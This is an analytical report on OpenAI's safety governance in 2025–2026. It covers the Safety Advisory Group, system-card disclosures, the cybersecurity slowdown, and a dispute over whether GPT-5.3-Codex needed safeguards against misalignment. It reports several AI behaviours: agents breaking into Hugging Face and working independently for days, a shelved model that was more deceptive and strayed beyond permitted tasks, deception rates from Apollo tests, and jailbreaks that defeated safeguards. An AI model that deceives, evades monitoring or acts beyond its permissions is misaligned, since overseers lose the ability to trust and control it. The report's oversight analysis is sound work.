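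Leadership also accepted the group's recommendation to treat ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as High, which brought restrictions. An executive eager to avoid them could have insisted on more proof first. Leadership's decision to accept the recommendation without that proof is better evidence of good conduct than its acceptance of the finding that the safeguards were sufficient, which allowed OpenAI to launch.

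The sceptical explanation is that the SAG depends on leadership, which appoints its members and can disregard their advice. Members who doubted the safeguards might reasonably expect that objecting would achieve little and lose them their place. They might also come to share the assumptions of colleagues who had worked for months on a launch. Either could lead to the same favourable findings without anyone acting in bad faith.

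The system cards cannot show which explanation is right, because OpenAI publishes a card when it releases a model. Suppose the SAG found a model's safeguards inadequate and leadership agreed. OpenAI would either cancel the release and normally publish no card, or improve the safeguards and publish the group's later, favourable finding. If leadership overruled the group, the public would learn of it only if OpenAI disclosed the disagreement or someone leaked it. One would therefore expect roughly the same long series of favourable cards whether the group was strict or compliant.

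Cases in which OpenAI visibly gave something up to follow the group's advice would be more informative. GPT-5 could have been such a case, since OpenAI launched it while still patching a jailbreak that defeated every layer of protection. Either the SAG did not ask OpenAI to finish the patch first or leadership did not wait. This slightly favours the sceptical explanation, although a group that trusted OpenAI to catch and ban attackers could have judged a delay unnecessary. GPT-6.2 Astra is evidence against that explanation, because before releasing that model, OpenAI repaired the weak refusals that SecureBio had found. It is unclear whether the SAG played any part in the repair.

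### The slowdown before GPT-6 Astra

Leadership's response to bad news is easier to see outside biology. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Soon afterwards, OpenAI found that another model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. It then slowed its work:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning of its latest models intended for release |
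| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large run after introducing new safety and security requirements |
| 1 September | Designated Astra Critical in cybersecurity and judged its safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |

According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the finding of 7 August also led OpenAI to expand its safety testing and pause internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the changes had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI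 expects staff to pause the work if the monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

These were substantial sacrifices for a company racing its competitors, and they are evidence that leadership would sometimes let a safety concern interfere with its plans.

But leadership could act more easily in this case because OpenAI's models had already broken into another company's systems. To act on a finding about biology, leadership has to make sacrifices before anything has gone wrong. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

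The framework also required some kind of slowdown, because OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had worked out the safeguards. OpenAI let some training and evaluation of Astra continue under the new security requirements and kept other work paused until staff could bring it up to standard. This honoured the promise only if those requirements amounted to the safeguards that the framework had left unspecified. If they did, leadership followed the rule even though it slowed the company's work, which is what one would hope to see in biology.

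The SAG's part in the slowdown is unclear. OpenAI did not mention the group in its posts of 18 August and 1 September, or in its *Safety overview* (2026), the summary it issued with the release. According to the full system card, the SAG made a recommendation on the public launch. The framework gives the group a fast track for urgent risks, so it may have recommended the pauses too. Leadership or the research teams could equally have ordered them without waiting for its advice.

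### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 28 September 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do.

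OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is the best public evidence that the company will hold back a finished model because of an internal safety test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, says that the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks after the news of the shelving, so the decision only delayed its plans.

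Still, the incentives in that case differed from those in biology. Customers do not want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back. Stricter biology safeguards usually make a model less useful to the scientists who pay for it. An executive who shelves a badly behaved model might resist delaying a well-behaved one over the risk that a few determined users could extract dangerous information from it.

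It is also unclear whether the SAG recommended the shelving. It could have done so under the framework, because the safeguards for a model that is Critical in cybersecurity must address harmful actions the model takes on its own initiative. But Jain gave the public explanation.

### The reorganization of the safety teams

Meanwhile, OpenAI changed who was responsible for the evidence that reaches the SAG. In July 2026, Johannes Heidecke, who had led its safety systems for two years, left the company during a restructuring. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Wired report that the safety teams would now answer to Mia Glaese, in the new position of vice president of research and safety. Jain became interim head of safety systems.

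Since the merger, the people who assess a model report to an executive who also has research responsibilities. If that executive wants a model finished, staff may hesitate to write a damaging Safeguards Report, and the SAG depends on those reports. But the merger could also improve safeguards. Some, such as the stronger refusals in GPT-6 Astra, have to be trained into a model, and safety staff may get better results if they work with the people doing the training from the start.

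In August, the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Other journalists repeated the report, including Dent (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. But an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the company had research leaders for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

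Both accounts describe separate people handling separate risks, and they differ mainly on whether those people still form a team. Constantin argued that the more important change was that no single team now had a full view of the risks.

This may matter less for biology than the headlines suggested. In April 2025, OpenAI told Obsolete that it had spread its preparedness work across several teams and consolidated governance under the SAG, so the group judged ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 soon after OpenAI had adopted a similar arrangement. OpenAI later moved back towards central leadership. It advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). It filled the post with Dylan Scandinaro, a safety specialist from Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro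 to lead AI safety*. OpenAI did not mention Scandinaro in its August statement.

There is no public sign that OpenAI changed the SAG. If specialists in each area now work separately, the group becomes more important because it weighs all the evidence on a model together. But repeated changes of this kind are a problem because OpenAI reuses safeguards from one model to the next, and a new manager may not know which of the original assumptions were uncertain.

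### The rewriting of the framework

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring its safeguards for training and deployment together. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite and noted that most of the document dated from 2023. The reason for the change is that the framework requires safeguards against misuse of a High model only before an external release, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing.

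On 28 September, OpenAI gave an idea of the new approach in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk that industries such as aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

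OpenAI appears not to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. It was still using the High threshold when it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The SAG therefore still seems to advise leadership, which makes the decisions.

The main question for the SAG is whether OpenAI will also ask it to judge safety cases for training. Leadership might find it easier to accept an objection at that stage, before the company had announced a product or promised it to customers. However, the group already reviews every major release and would have many more decisions to make. The public would also be less likely to learn the outcome, since a training run has no launch date to miss. The choice will matter most in biology if a model approaches Critical, because someone will then have to decide whether OpenAI may keep training a model that could help design a new pathogen.

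## What OpenAI disclosed, and what outsiders could check

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI keeps an internal record of the reports that the SAG receives, the group's decision and its reasoning. For major releases, OpenAI promised to publish less than this: the scope of its testing, its results in each tracked area, its "reasoning for the deployment decision" and any other decisive context. For a model beyond the High threshold, it would also publish information about the safeguards. It could redact or summarize any of this where necessary, for instance to protect safety or intellectual property.

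OpenAI largely kept that promise in the system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, which describe the safeguards for both models even though OpenAI had treated them as High without determining that they were High. But the promise was modest, and readers of the two cards still cannot retrace how the SAG reached its judgment.

### What the 2025 cards left out

The table compares the two cards with what the framework requires OpenAI to set out internally or publicly.

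| Element | Where the framework requires it | ChatGPT agent card | GPT-5 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes to harm | Internal Safeguards Report | Summarized: two pathways and a list of likely evasions, without the detailed attack map | Summarized: the same pathways in brief, plus the risks of the API |
| Safeguards mapped to each route | Internal report, with general information for the public | Summarized: a description of each layer, not matched to routes | Summarized in the same way |
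| Efficacy results | Internal report | Published: selected results, without the sizes of the main test sets | Published: new red-teaming results, plus July's scores for the classifier and monitor |
| Efficacy thresholds | Set for each safeguard, with no promise to publish | Withheld, except for one: at least 0.95 recall for the topical classifier | Withheld |
| Residual risk | Internal report | Summarized: reasons for accepting each risk, but no estimate of its size | Summarized in the same way |
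| Limitations | Internal report | Summarized: caveats beside individual tests | Summarized: similar caveats and a mention of the open jailbreak |
| Reasons for deployment | Public | Summarized: why OpenAI thought the remaining risk small enough | Summarized: much the same argument |
| The SAG's own reasoning | Internal record only | Withheld | Withheld |

OpenAI's one stated reason for withholding material was that the internal report contained details unsuitable for publication, such as information that could help attackers. It repeated this reason in its GPT-5 card. This is a good reason to withhold some things. UK AISI found jailbreaks more easily because it could read OpenAI's content policy and the monitors' reasoning, so publishing those would probably have helped attackers too.

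That reason does less to justify withholding numbers, because an attacker learns little from the size of a test set or the lowest recall OpenAI would accept. OpenAI did publish one such minimum, and it later gave more figures for its cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that red teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks that would defeat its cybersecurity monitor, and found six that worked completely and 14 that worked in part. That is about 229 hours for each complete jailbreak, although UK AISI needed only about ten hours to develop one that worked with repeated tries. OpenAI promised to fix the red teamers' jailbreaks but decided not to delay the release over them, because the monitor was only one of several safeguards.

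With those figures, readers could dispute the decision. Mowshowitz argued in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that if testers had found six complete jailbreaks, many more must exist. Nobody could calculate a similar rate for the main red-teaming campaign for ChatGPT agent, because OpenAI gave the number of submissions but not the hours testers spent.

The SAG's reasoning is harder to publish, since a frank discussion of safeguards would mention their weaknesses. OpenAI could still have disclosed which evidence the group relied on most, whether members disagreed and whether the group set conditions. Omitting this didn't break a commitment, because OpenAI promised only an internal record in its framework.

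Outsiders also have limited ways to test the safeguards. OpenAI's usage policies forbid users to bypass its protective measures, so a researcher who attacks the biology safeguards without permission risks a ban. Participants in the bug bounty have permission, but they must sign a non-disclosure agreement. As a result, most of what the public learned in 2025 about invited testers' findings came from OpenAI's own system cards.

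### How outside experts judged the safeguards

Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, was one of the most favourable assessments. It recommended several of OpenAI's practices to other developers. OpenAI had classified the agent as High without definitive evidence, published a detailed system card, brought in outside red teamers and set up monitoring to continue after release. It had also consulted people who work on biosecurity, including at a July 2025 biodefence summit for government researchers and nonprofits.

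Teran's praise for OpenAI's approach is well founded, but Teran did not claim that the safeguards would work. Teran wrote that the real test would be how they performed over the following months, and listed several questions OpenAI had yet to answer.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the AI Lab Watch blog, was more critical. But in his post on ChatGPT agent, he rated OpenAI's work as similar in quality to Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's, and better than every other AI company's. He thought Anthropic did better in other ways.

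Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that readers could not tell what the evaluations meant. OpenAI had concluded that the agent was below High in cybersecurity and self-improvement, but he doubted that its tests had shown the model's full ability. He also could not tell how OpenAI translated scores into risk, or what score would have worried it. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that its tests gave only a lower bound on the model's ability, which partly answers the first objection but not the second.

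On misuse, he considered the model's training and the monitor moderately robust, but expected sophisticated users to get past them more often than the published scores indicated. OpenAI answered in the card that those scores came from some of the hardest prompts the model would receive, and that an attacker would also have to avoid a ban.

OpenAI has since answered some of the two writers' questions:

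| Question | Raised by | OpenAI's answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| How well do the safeguards resist jailbreaks? | Teran | It published more tests with later models, and by 2026 accepted that universal jailbreaks probably exist |
| How quickly can OpenAI detect and stop an attacker? | Teran | It has described the process but given no typical time |
| How will it vet researchers for trusted access? | Teran | It verifies organizations and reviews their plans, but has not said how many it accepts or rejects |
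| What test score would be worrying? | Stein-Perlman | It published its High thresholds for four biology tests with GPT-6 Astra |
| Can banned users simply open new accounts? | Stein-Perlman | It has measures to stop them, whose details it keeps private |

The most important unanswered question is how quickly OpenAI bans users and fixes jailbreaks, because its case relies on catching an attacker within weeks or months. OpenAI could publish average times for both without revealing how its detectors work.

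Stein-Perlman worried less about misuse of OpenAI's products than about someone stealing a model or a model acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI's cards were least informative about how the company had met the framework's provisions on these two risks.

### Whether security met the High standard

For any High model in biology, the framework requires security controls that meet its High standard, chiefly to prevent theft of the model. An appendix lists the practices that make up this standard, including:

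- threat models that cover both outside attackers and insiders
- several layers of protection, with strict limits on who can reach a model
- approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure
- monitoring by on-call staff at all hours, and deliberate attempts to break in
- regular audits by third parties, with a public summary of the main findings

In a short security passage in each 2025 card, OpenAI mentioned access control, hardened infrastructure, monitoring, limits on what can leave its systems, and teams that look for intruders and disloyal staff. Many of these measures match the list, but OpenAI did not state in either passage that its controls met the High standard, and it mentioned no third-party audit.

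The two passages are nearly identical. In February 2026, OpenAI used the text again for GPT-5.3-Codex, and it still referred to protecting the weights "used to power ChatGPT agent". The leftover name suggests that nobody wrote the passage from a fresh assessment of the new model. The reuse does not show that security was poor, since much of a company's security protects all its models at once.

A charitable reader could infer that OpenAI believed it met the standard. The company wrote that by treating the agent as High it was "activating the associated safeguards", and the framework lists security controls among the safeguard guidelines for biology. Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI probably believed this, but found its wording ambiguous. OpenAI could have clarified this in one sentence, but does not appear to have answered the criticism.

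Even a clear claim to have met the standard would have been hard to check. The standard lists practices, such as adopting "Zero Trust principles" (verifying every user and device instead of trusting those already inside the network), but does not specify which attackers OpenAI should be able to stop. A company could follow every practice and still have a model stolen by a well-resourced government. Stein-Perlman called the standard weak and vague, and said it would be practically impossible for outsiders to disprove a claim to have met it.

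When version 2 of the framework came out, he had proposed in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI say which threats and attackers it planned to withstand and which it did not. He also suggested it could adopt stronger principles, such as making it very hard even for staff to download a model's weights. He noted that OpenAI had previously declined to share its security incidents.

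OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, gives more detail. It lists encrypted weights, access that requires several people's approval, detailed logs and personnel screening. It also cites SOC 2 Type II audits, which examine whether a company's controls worked over a period, and certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. These are stronger evidence than OpenAI's own description because independent auditors did the checking. However, they cover security management in general and do not show that OpenAI could stop a particular kind of thief. The framework also came out ten months after ChatGPT agent, so readers cannot use it to confirm which controls were in place when the agent was released.

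### The missing misalignment report

The framework also deals with misaligned models, which might cause harm without any person intending it. It lists "research categories", abilities that OpenAI studies but does not yet track as closely as biology. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient for a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. OpenAI's listed response for this category is to "require a 'misalignment' safeguards report" if a model is High or Critical in any tracked area.

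In such a report, OpenAI would argue that the model will not cause severe harm on its own initiative. It could claim that the model cannot carry out harmful tasks alone, or that its values or obedience to instructions would prevent it from trying. It could instead claim that people and monitoring systems would catch the model in time, or that it lacks the access it would need.

The ChatGPT agent card contains no misalignment report, as Stein-Perlman pointed out in July 2025. He added that OpenAI had tested earlier models for scheming, or covertly working against their developers, but apparently not ChatGPT agent. The safeguards section of the GPT-5 card deals only with biological and chemical misuse.

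OpenAI did publish some evidence that would belong in such a report. The agent could not complete either of two simulated attacks on a computer network, even with hints, which suggests it lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI had also restricted the network access of the agent's coding tool. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported tests by Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems. In situations designed to provoke deception, gpt-5-thinking acted deceptively about 4% of the time, compared with 8% for o3 and 28% for the helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking. But the model often reasoned about the purpose of the tests, so Apollo could not easily tell whether it was being honest or behaving well to pass them.

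Whether OpenAI should have turned this evidence into a formal report depends on how one reads the framework. The case for a binding duty is that the response uses the word "require" and sets a definite condition. Both models seem to meet that condition, if treating a model as High counts the same as finding that it is High.

The case against is stronger. OpenAI labeled the column "Potential response" and added that it would decide how autonomy should affect its governance as the category matured. The framework has a separate table of requirements for each tracked area, and its entry for High models in biology does not mention misalignment. Stein-Perlman also noticed this, writing in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards of this kind.

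The other research categories support the same reading. For the ability to undermine safeguards, for example, OpenAI's response is to make its safeguards robust to "the discovered capability", which makes sense only once a model has shown that capability. By analogy, a misalignment report would be due when a model has long-range autonomy and is also High in a tracked area.

On that reading, OpenAI did not clearly break a commitment in 2025. But the need for a report then depends on whether a model has long-range autonomy, and Stein-Perlman found no sign that OpenAI was measuring this. OpenAI could have filled the gap by explaining in the ChatGPT agent card why the failed network attacks ruled out long-range autonomy.

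Mowshowitz strongly objected from the start to OpenAI's decision to make long-range autonomy a research category. He argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the ability was emerging quickly and needed tracking at the top level. OpenAI explained that its threat models for autonomy were not yet mature enough.

Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) made a broader criticism in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They analysed which actions the framework demands, encourages or allows, and reached the conclusion stated in the title. OpenAI did build substantial safeguards in biology, so their criticism applies to the framework's guarantees and not necessarily to the company's conduct. The phrase "potential response" shows how weak those guarantees are, because OpenAI can require the report or not without contradicting the text.

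### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A similar question arose in February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February and treated it as High in biology and cybersecurity. It was the first model treated as High in cybersecurity, and the framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of such models. This rule is in the framework's main table of requirements, which makes it firmer than the items in the column of potential responses.

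OpenAI had not put those safeguards in place. It wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, and that it would clarify this in future versions. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy.

The text gives OpenAI some support. The requirement has no condition about autonomy, but the column beside it describes the risk of a model escaping OpenAI's controls as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. If the safeguards exist to address that risk, a model without long-range autonomy may not need them.

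The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments and therefore California's new AI safety law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It added that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the rule ambiguous.

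OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. A spokesperson said that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the SAG, had confirmed this. OpenAI had disclosed a specific SAG judgment to defend itself, but it again gave only the conclusion, so outsiders could not tell how the group had weighed the evidence.

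That evidence was mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in one set of tests by Irregular, an AI security company. But US government testers saw it keep making progress over tens of hours of work, and OpenAI wrote that its own cybersecurity tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". OpenAI conceded that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It had been monitoring its staff's use of the model and saw little sign of misalignment, but it reviewed that use only afterwards. OpenAI accepted that such monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use.

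Mowshowitz made the most persuasive criticism. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. He praised that decision but argued that, by the same logic, OpenAI should have assumed the model was autonomous until it could show otherwise. OpenAI instead relied on a lack of evidence, in an area where it admitted its tests were weak. It also announced its narrower reading in the system card of the model that benefited from it.

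He had mixed feelings about the law. It let the public hold OpenAI to its framework, but it also penalized the company for making good commitments and for admitting that it had not met them. He thought fines of a few million dollars would be too small to delay a release. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The autonomy argument became harder to make in July 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face. In a later Fortune article, Nolan (2026) reported that the models involved had apparently worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. OpenAI did not say whether the models met its Critical threshold. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and oversight from the board's Safety and Security Committee, and would publish a technical report.

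The episode also matters for biology because one of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI treated as High in both biology and cybersecurity. If the model had long-range autonomy, either reading of the research categories would call for a misalignment report, and OpenAI could avoid one only by relying on the word "potential".

### What the law added

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent before the main legal duties on such models took effect. The European Union's duties began in August 2025, the month GPT-5 was released, and California's began in January 2026. In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets both. The document is the safety framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires from large developers, and the public summary of a fuller framework that OpenAI maintains under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose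 AI.

In biology, the new document brings much of the Preparedness Framework into this legal setting. The document's second and third risk tiers use nearly the same definitions as the framework's High and Critical. OpenAI also commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless further measures "sufficiently minimize" it, but still gives no numerical definition of that phrase.

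The two regimes differ in what they reveal and to whom:

| | California's act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The governance framework, and a transparency report on each covered model | The governance framework, as a summary of the fuller one |
| For regulators | Reports of critical safety incidents, and summaries of the risks of using models internally | The fuller framework, a detailed Model Report on each covered model, and reports of serious incidents |
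| The SAG's reasoning | No duty to publish it | No duty to publish it, though regulators should see OpenAI's justification for accepting the risks |

OpenAI also publishes details of its assessments in its system cards, so the public may learn little more about a given model than it did in 2025. The act's rules on redactions are a more useful change for California's public. Companies may redact information for reasons such as public safety and trade secrets, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. OpenAI's single phrase about information useful to attackers would be a thin explanation by that standard.

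European regulators should be able to examine OpenAI's written justification for accepting a model's risks, which the public cannot see. The Code requires OpenAI to include it in the Model Report for the European Commission's AI Office. The SAG's recommendations inform that justification, but officials would not necessarily see the recommendations themselves or learn whether the group had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership.

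The EU rules also require OpenAI to revisit its conclusions. It must update a Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as a serious incident or further training, has materially undermined its case. For its most capable models, it must decide every six months whether an update is needed. It can skip the update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. OpenAI now releases models so often that the last exception could apply regularly.

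California's act makes a company's published framework enforceable, so it matters which document counts as that framework. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the critics treated the Preparedness Framework as the binding document. Three months later, OpenAI designated the Frontier Governance Framework for that role. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework also covers practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

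This division may make the Preparedness Framework's more specific promises harder to enforce. The new document does not repeat the rule that High capability in cybersecurity triggers misalignment safeguards, and it describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. OpenAI did not link the change to the dispute, and it had an ordinary reason to write a separate document, since the two legal regimes define risks differently from its own policy. The act still prohibits misleading statements about compliance, and OpenAI must publish and justify any material change to the new framework within 30 days. In February, OpenAI announced a narrower reading of a rule in a note to a system card. It could not do this again if the change were material and the rule were in the new document.

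OpenAI lobbied against the California bill in 2025, but in August 2026, the month after the Hugging Face break-in was disclosed, it said the act should go further, according to Fortune (2026). One expert told the magazine that stricter rules might help prevent a catastrophe but could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering its competitors.
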